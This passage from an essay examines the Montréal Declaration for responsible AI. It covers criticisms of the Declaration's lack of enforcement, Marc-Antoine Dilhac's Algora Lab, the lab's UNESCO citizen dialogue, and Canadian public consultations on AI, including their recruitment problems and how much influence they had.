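There is better evidence that people have used the text as a basis for other work. An activity report covering 2018-2022 lists outreach and implementation projects and sets future priorities, according to the notice from the Montréal Declaration (2022). The report draws on consultations with the Declaration's drafters, partners and signatory organisations, so it is an account by people involved in the work. In 2023 the Declaration's own call for projects funded two studies at the Université de Montréal. A further project, on access to AI for people with disabilities, received $13,276, according to the Montréal Declaration website. The site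 also lists a play and an AMF report on AI in finance among the projects and linked initiatives. A summer school on AI and human rights attracted about forty participants from 20 countries in June 2023, according to the Montréal Declaration home page. This work is useful, but small in scale for a document meant to guide an industry.

The most practical tool is *Ethical reflection guide on AIS* (Marchildon, Jacob and Marcoux, 2021), a questionnaire from Obvia, a Québec research network on the social effects of AI. They wrote it in October 2021 for an unnamed organisation, and the English translation followed in October 2025. It turns the ten principles into 41 questions for teams that design or run AI systems, such as whether their system could lead to discrimination. The team answers on a scale from "a lot" to "no" and suggests improvements.

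Marchildon and colleagues also improve on the Declaration in one respect, by asking whether the team can trace the different parts of its system in case of problems or legal action. This would help establish who was at fault when Melody fails. But the team marks its own answers, no score counts as failing, and "not applicable" is always an option, even for the question about letting citizens deliberate.

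### Criticism of the text

The lack of enforcement is the most common complaint about documents of this kind. Raso compares the Declaration with the codes of engineers and lawyers, which are just as broad but are backed by licences, complaints procedures and officials who impose penalties. Responsible AI, she argues, makes its commitments without "teeth". She also quotes Jonathan Roberge, Marius Senneville and Kevin Morin, who object in *How to Translate Artificial Intelligence?* (2020) that the clauses are so broad that they "do not even specifically address AI". The objection is fair for clause 1.1, but the clause on chatbots does specifically address AI.

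Dilhac told the Commons committee that the Declaration was not binding but was meant to guide standards, legislation and regulation. He compared it to the Helsinki Declaration, the World Medical Association's non-binding principles for research on human subjects. The comparison is good, but it also helps his critics. Helsinki matters because ethics committees can refuse to approve a study and journals can refuse to publish it. In 2019 Dilhac said the team was still working on turning its principles into industrial standards. He also said companies must stop wanting to write the ethical principles in place of citizens and experts, and the laws in place of parliaments.

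Ben Wagner, a researcher known for arguing that companies use ethics to escape regulation, defended the Declaration before the same committee. In his testimony on openparliament.ca, he said he "explicitly wouldn't include" it among the ethical frameworks he was criticising. He didn't explain why, but he said a serious framework has external participation, external oversight, transparent decision-making and standards that are not arbitrary. The Declaration does well on participation but has no external oversight. Its decision-making was partly transparent, since the team published a long report but hardly explained why it kept some values and dropped others. Wagner's exemption therefore looks generous by his own criteria, though it still carries some weight because he is a critic of such frameworks.

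One of Raso's two deeper objections is that the Declaration separates human from machine too sharply. Its preamble describes autonomous systems that perform tasks once thought possible only for "natural intelligence", such as processing large quantities of information. She replies that no individual ever did this alone, without colleagues, records, instruments and institutions. When a government wrongly refuses someone a benefit, a database, software, a caseworker and a ministry together produce the decision. Raso would therefore give separate duties to the people involved at each point, including those who build the databases and those who train front-line staff.

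This is the most useful criticism of the text because it explains what is wrong with 9.1 and 9.5. Both clauses treat a harmful decision as coming either from a person or from an AIS. The Declaration does acknowledge the people behind these systems, for example in its clause on working conditions, but it rarely assigns duties to any of them in particular.

She also objects that the Declaration treats present harms as future ones. The title refers to the "development" of AI, the scenarios were set in 2025, and the drafters seem to have paid little attention to systems already in use at borders and in policing. Dilhac's testimony contains a partial reply, that society must act before the digital infrastructure is complete and hard to change. That is a good reason to look ahead, but it doesn't justify overlooking people who are treated badly by existing systems. Clause 6.1 forbids systems that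 "reinforce, or reproduce" discrimination, which assumes that discrimination already exists, but it doesn't identify any system that should be switched off.

Raso overreaches when she suggests that the Declaration would accept hierarchies based on race or gender, since clause 6.1 names sexual and ethnic differences among the forbidden grounds of discrimination. She also suspects that the phrase "sentient beings" could serve to divide human populations, but philosophers normally use it to include animals rather than to exclude people. She is more persuasive when she asks who decides, under clause 1.4, which gains in well-being outweigh the ill-being a system causes. The clause doesn't require that the people who suffer be the ones who benefit.

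Thierry Ménissier, a political philosopher at Grenoble who also supervised Bretel's study, read the Declaration as a political text in *Un « moment machiavélien » pour l'intelligence artificielle ?* (2020). "Machiavellian moment" is the historian J. G. A. Pocock's phrase for the point when a republic confronts its fragility and must rely on active citizens and sound institutions to survive. By that standard, the Declaration offers more on citizens than on institutions.

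Roberge, Senneville and Morin make the most hostile argument. As Raso reports it, they think the Declaration defines in advance the problems it claims to solve, and so gives each participant a limited part in solving them. They also think it mentions dangers mainly to show awareness, that criticism ends up "more or less neutralized, if not recycled" as justification, and that the Declaration avoids the question of whether certain technologies should exist.

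The argument is hard to test, because a team that ignored its critics would look guilty too, but one way is to trace what happened to a particular criticism. Several workshop participants attacked the idea that technology can organise society rationally. The preamble likewise calls ruling society through algorithms "an old pipe dream". The closest of the 62 clauses, 2.2, forbids using AIS to impose a lifestyle through "oppressive" surveillance or incentives. The criticism therefore produced a prohibition, but a narrow one with a large loophole, because people rarely describe their own surveillance as oppressive.

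Dilhac's testimony gives some further support to Roberge and his colleagues. One of his three reasons for consulting the public was that AI needs public trust to spread, and only participation can sustain that trust. His own objection to valuing toleration as a means to truth applies equally to valuing deliberation as a means to trust, since a good advertising campaign might build trust for less money. The objection doesn't apply to his other two reasons, that AI affects everyone and that experts alone can't settle conflicts of values.

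Dilhac and Abrassart replied to the charge that guiding AI means endorsing it by arguing that criticism alone would not stop the technology, and that AI is not good or bad in itself, so the question is which uses are acceptable. They grant that the objections have a basis in history. Their reply works against someone who wants to stop all AI research, but less well against someone who wants to stop a particular use, because such efforts sometimes succeed. Raso notes that San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, have banned their police from using facial recognition.

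## Algora Lab, UNESCO and Dilhac's later work, 2019 to 2026

In 2019 Dilhac founded Algora Lab, a laboratory at the Université de Montréal that studies AI ethics and organises public deliberation about it. The lab kept much of the 2018 method, including the small groups and the invented scenarios, but its largest projects were for other institutions. Dilhac and his colleagues had run the Montréal workshops and then written the Declaration themselves, but when the lab worked for UNESCO and the Canadian government, others set the agenda and decided what to do with the results.

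Dilhac became a Canada CIFAR AI Chair at Mila in 2019. In the same period, he joined the federal government's Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence and the OECD's network of AI experts, and co-directed the work on deliberation at Obvia. In 2021, he supervised and analysed a European consultation for the Council of Europe committee preparing a legal instrument on AI, according to his DeepFest conference speaker profile, *Marc-Antoine Dilhac*.

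Some of these posts have probably ended. Mila's *Marc-Antoine Dilhac* lists his CIFAR chair as running from 2019 to 2024. DeepFest still listed him as a member of the advisory council in March 2024, and IVADO included him among the researchers in its AI ethics group in 2026. It is unclear which of the other posts he still holds.

### Opening research ethics to outsiders

In an October 2019 presentation, *Enjeux de l'éthique de la recherche en innovation numérique*, Dilhac argued that approval by an ethics committee is not enough to make AI research ethical. One of his examples was a study in which Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski trained neural networks to guess people's sexual orientation from their faces. The study used more than 35,000 photographs. Dilhac asked where the photographs came from, where the researchers kept the data on sexuality, and what happened to it after the project ended.

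As a remedy, he proposed that every project include researchers from several disciplines, some of them competent in ethics, and non-academics with a stake in it, such as patients, their families and the professionals who work with them. He thought it desirable, but not necessary, to add citizens with no connection to the project, through occasional workshops or a regular panel.

He applied this to Autism Glass, a Stanford project that used smart glasses to help autistic children recognise the emotions on other people's faces. Dilhac asked about people other than the patients and families who would obviously be consulted, and about bias in software that reads emotions. The glasses point a camera at whoever the child looks at, so classmates and strangers have an interest that neither the child nor the parents represent. Consulting outsiders therefore seems necessary here. Dilhac may have made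 it optional because nobody could convene a citizens' panel for every study, but a better rule would require it whenever a technology acts on people who haven't chosen to use it.

The lab explained its general approach in a short guide for anyone who wants to organise a workshop. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Dilhac, Mai and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three ways to involve citizens. Consultation collects the opinions people already have. Deliberation is an exchange of arguments aimed at a collective decision, and it can change what people want. In co-construction, citizens take part from the first ideas to the finished product.

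The guide's rules for discussion are fairly permissive. Participants are equals, nobody may exclude an opinion held in good faith without discussing it, and everyone must support their opinions with arguments in public. Unlike Dilhac's 2014 book, the guide doesn't require participants to limit themselves to public reason. This is close to the less demanding standard that Daoust proposed, and it suits a workshop better because a facilitator can't easily control which reasons people give.

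### The UNESCO dialogue

UNESCO decided in 2019 to write a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, and a group of experts produced a first draft in May 2020, with 58 policy recommendations under 11 headings. UNESCO then opened three consultations: an online survey, meetings with interested organisations in different countries and regions, and a deliberation that included ordinary citizens. Algora Lab organised the deliberation with Mila and called it the Open Dialogue on AI Ethics. *Le dialogue inclusif sur l’éthique de l’IA* (Noiseau, Lanteigne and colleagues, 2021) is the main account of it. All seven authors, including Dilhac, are from the lab, so the organisers were evaluating their own work.

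The team had planned to meet people in person, but moved almost everything online because of the pandemic. According to Algora Lab's *ODAI UNESCO* (2020), the sessions ran from 15 July to 10 August. To reach so many countries in under a month, the team recruited local facilitators through academic, professional, diplomatic and personal networks, and trained each one individually. The facilitators helped find participants, led the discussion in a language the group shared, and wrote a summary.

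Each group received an illustrated scenario on one of seven themes, such as education, the environment or access to data. The participants judged whether the related parts of UNESCO's draft answered the main ethical questions in the scenario, were relevant to it, and could be applied in a particular place. Groups could also reword a recommendation or propose a new policy.

611 people from 54 countries took part. Of these, 287 attended 37 workshops that each lasted two and three-quarter hours, and the other 324 attended 11 shorter, larger sessions that the team called *délibinaires*, a cross between a deliberation and a webinar. Noiseau and colleagues admit that the shorter format let people express opinions but did not fully allow them to form new ones or reach a common decision. By the guide's definitions, those 324 people (53% of participants) were in something closer to a consultation,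 so 287 is a better figure for the number who deliberated.

Men and women took part almost equally, and 41% of those who answered a survey afterwards identified with a marginalised group. But 73% of participants had a university degree, and 65% of survey respondents were aged 18 to 34. Noiseau and colleagues reply that they were looking for arguments on which people in different places converged, not a representative sample of the world's population. They found common positions across cultures, but the convergence was clearest in countries with several workshops, where participants had similar education, social class and knowledge of AI. Their agreement may therefore come from their similar backgrounds rather than from the strength of the arguments.

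Noiseau and colleagues also argue on philosophical grounds that deliberation makes political decisions more legitimate, because the decisions reflect citizens' real interests instead of their apparent ones, a distinction they take from Rousseau. This argument is risky for pluralists, because somebody has to say which interests are real, and an organiser who claims to know can overrule the participants. Their other argument is safer, because it gives the result some legitimacy even if nobody can identify those interests. It relies instead on people in a deliberation having equal standing and deciding for reasons that everyone knows.

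### The charge of tokenism

The harshest criticism came from participants in a session for Indigenous people from several countries. They described UNESCO's consultation, and to some extent the lab's, as tokenism, meaning that it included them superficially or for show. They thought the organisers had fixed the agenda and the results in advance. They also objected to being consulted so late, and asked UNESCO to involve Indigenous peoples from the start.

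Noiseau and colleagues largely concede the point about timing. As far as they knew, UNESCO had not consulted Indigenous peoples specifically before the experts began work, so participants were reacting to a document they had no part in writing. They add that participants probably knew how soon the lab had to submit its report, which may have made them doubt that their views would be considered. That doubt was reasonable, since UNESCO's next version of the text is dated 7 September 2020, four weeks after the workshops ended.

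The team handled dissent better than in 2018. Noiseau and colleagues discuss a French consultation on nanotechnology whose organisers excluded a participant because he insisted that the technology served only private control over living things. They treated his selection as a recruitment failure. To avoid this, the lab encouraged its facilitators to report irreconcilable positions, which can help minority views survive in a summary, even though most workshops reached agreement. It also held separate sessions for women and non-binary people, for young people and for the Mi'kmaq, an Indigenous people in Canada.

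### Did the dialogue change the Recommendation?

UNESCO commissioned the dialogue and received a report on it, and the experts then revised their draft. Noiseau and colleagues go further and write that the dialogue "actively contributed" to the second version. They highlight five concerns that it passed on:

- inequalities of power between countries
- the importance of local context in applying the text
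- discrimination that combines several grounds, such as race and sex
- the need for more recommendations on information and communication
- the emotional and relational effects of AI.

The adopted text matches some of these. In its preamble, UNESCO (2021) recognises that AI influences human thinking and interaction and affects communication and information. But communication and information were already within UNESCO's remit and in the first draft, so the match is weak evidence of influence. The three consultations also overlapped in purpose, so even a passage that was new in the second draft could have come from the survey or the regional meetings. To show influence, someone would have to find a specific proposal that came only from the dialogue and trace it into the text. The themes that Noiseau and colleagues list are too general for that.

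They wrote in 2021 that it remained to be seen whether UNESCO would keep the citizens' views. According to *UNESCO’s Open Dialogue On AI*, on the Montréal Declaration's own website, the participants' report and the experts' work "resulted in" the Recommendation. That leaves out the other two consultations. *UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Barcelona think tank CIDOB, is more accurate. It lists the dialogue as one of several sources of comments on a text that 193 member states adopted in November 2021. Dilhac directed the lab that ran one of the three consultations, but it would be wrong to call him an author of the Recommendation.

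In October 2020, Algora Lab invited facilitators, participants and the public to an online meeting to discuss what UNESCO had changed in the draft. Many consultations omit this step, but here participants could find out what had happened to their suggestions.

### Asking people in Canada

Dilhac's next large project began in 2020, when Canada's advisory council on AI set up a Public Awareness Working Group, which he co-chaired, at first with Catherine Riddell. Its mandate was to find ways to raise public awareness and "foster trust in AI". The government wanted trust because it thought AI adoption depended on it. This is an odd starting point for a deliberation, since the participants might conclude that a technology does not deserve their trust.

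The federal industry department, ISED, published the results in *Learning Together for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The group began with an online survey of 1,222 adults, which the polling firm Nanos Research carried out in November 2020. Nanos weighted the answers by age and gender but drew respondents from a panel rather than a random sample of the population. About 71% said they were at least somewhat familiar with AI. When asked whether AI could do each of 11 tasks, respondents answered correctly for 7 on average. Almost two-thirds thought AI could harm society, and about nine in ten wanted humans involved at every stage of its development.

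Algora Lab and CIFAR then helped to run 19 online workshops between 30 March and 13 May 2021. Thirteen were for the general public and attracted 750 registrations, but only 288 people came, from six of the ten provinces. The other six workshops involved 149 secondary-school pupils, whose teachers had signed up whole classes.

Recruitment was again a problem. The organisers invited more than 350 community organisations, yet 91% of the adults who gave details about themselves had a university degree, and only one had neither a degree nor a college diploma. The group had published the lab's guide partly to encourage people who felt unqualified to take part, but ISED reports that it failed to attract those without a university education or an existing interest in AI. A 20-page guide mainly reaches people who are already willing to read about the subject at that length. The group also failed to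 arrange any workshops with Indigenous communities, and blamed a lack of time, money and existing relationships.

Participants were generally positive about AI in the abstract but became more critical when they considered particular uses. In the survey after the public workshops, 74% said AI's social benefits were significant, but only 42% thought the benefits outweighed the negative effects, and 41% had no opinion. Some participants objected to the survey because it assumed that society should adopt AI.

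Participants in the government exercise, which was designed to foster trust, were most critical of AI in policing. They discussed it in nine sessions, and in all nine they called for strict control of AI used for mass surveillance or for predicting crime. Some suggested a complete ban. Participants also argued that predicting crime does nothing about its causes, and some would rather have used AI for crisis teams, therapy or prevention. Dilhac and Abrassart had asked the same kind of question about Melody.

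### Eight recommendations and no ban

None of the working group's eight recommendations would restrict the use of AI in policing. They propose:

- a national network to share materials and advice on public dialogue
- questions about AI in regular national surveys
- a free online course
- public dialogues to help develop policy
- government information campaigns
- ten years of funding for inclusion and accessibility
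- affordable high-speed internet everywhere
- promotion of citizen engagement, for example through the Montréal Declaration.

This is because the mandate covered awareness and engagement. ISED acknowledges that the workshops produced useful material on regulation and refers readers to a separate report on it. The recommendation on public dialogues does say the resulting policy should be able to limit AI as well as enable it. Still, the participants' most unanimous demand appears only as a finding, while the formal advice was mostly about educating the public and holding more dialogues. Dilhac also had a stake in some of this advice, since his lab organised such dialogues and the group recommended promoting the Declaration by name.

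The government published the report in February 2023, almost two years after the workshops, according to ISED's *Public Awareness Working Group* page. In 2026 the same page still listed a further report as forthcoming, on engagement with Indigenous communities, which the group had made the priority for its second phase. The government does not appear to have published a formal response to the eight recommendations.

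In autumn 2025 the government held another consultation, which it called a "sprint", on a new AI strategy. Over 11,300 people contributed in 30 days, according to the Government of Canada's *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026). Their requests included national AI literacy and risk-based regulation. These resemble the working group's advice on literacy and its participants' comments on regulation, but such requests are so common that the resemblance proves little.

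The sprint reached about 26 times as many people as the 2021 workshops, but by the guide's definition it was a consultation, because it collected opinions that people already had. meadowlakeNOW's *Critics, pollsters warn Canadians are wary of AI* (2026) reports critics' view that the government had not listened enough to Canadians. A government can collect 11,300 comments quickly, but having that many people debate each other takes longer.

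### Generative AI

The survey and the workshops took place before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so they measured what people thought about a technology that was about to change. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* describes the AI of 2021 as able to do only the specific tasks it was built for, and general AI as a distant goal. Its example of content generation is a newspaper article about the score of a sporting event. General-purpose models have since made that description outdated. The scenarios have aged better than the guide, because one of them, about a robot artist, led participants to discuss the value of human creativity.

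In their signed message at the front of the working group's report, Dilhac and Riddell cited ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E 2 as evidence that AI was developing faster than the public could follow. They thought such models could lead to useful new applications but also had "potential for misuse". They did not discuss a pause in AI development or catastrophic risks, and the message is too short to show what Dilhac thinks about either.

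According to CIFAR's profile, *Marc-Antoine Dilhac*, his research particularly emphasizes how new technologies change public relations and political structures. The three publications it lists are the 2014 book on toleration, the article on the UNESCO dialogue and a review of AI ethics in dentistry. None of them presents a theory of how AI changes politics. His work since 2019 has focused more on how citizens should deliberate on AI than on how AI might affect their ability to deliberate.
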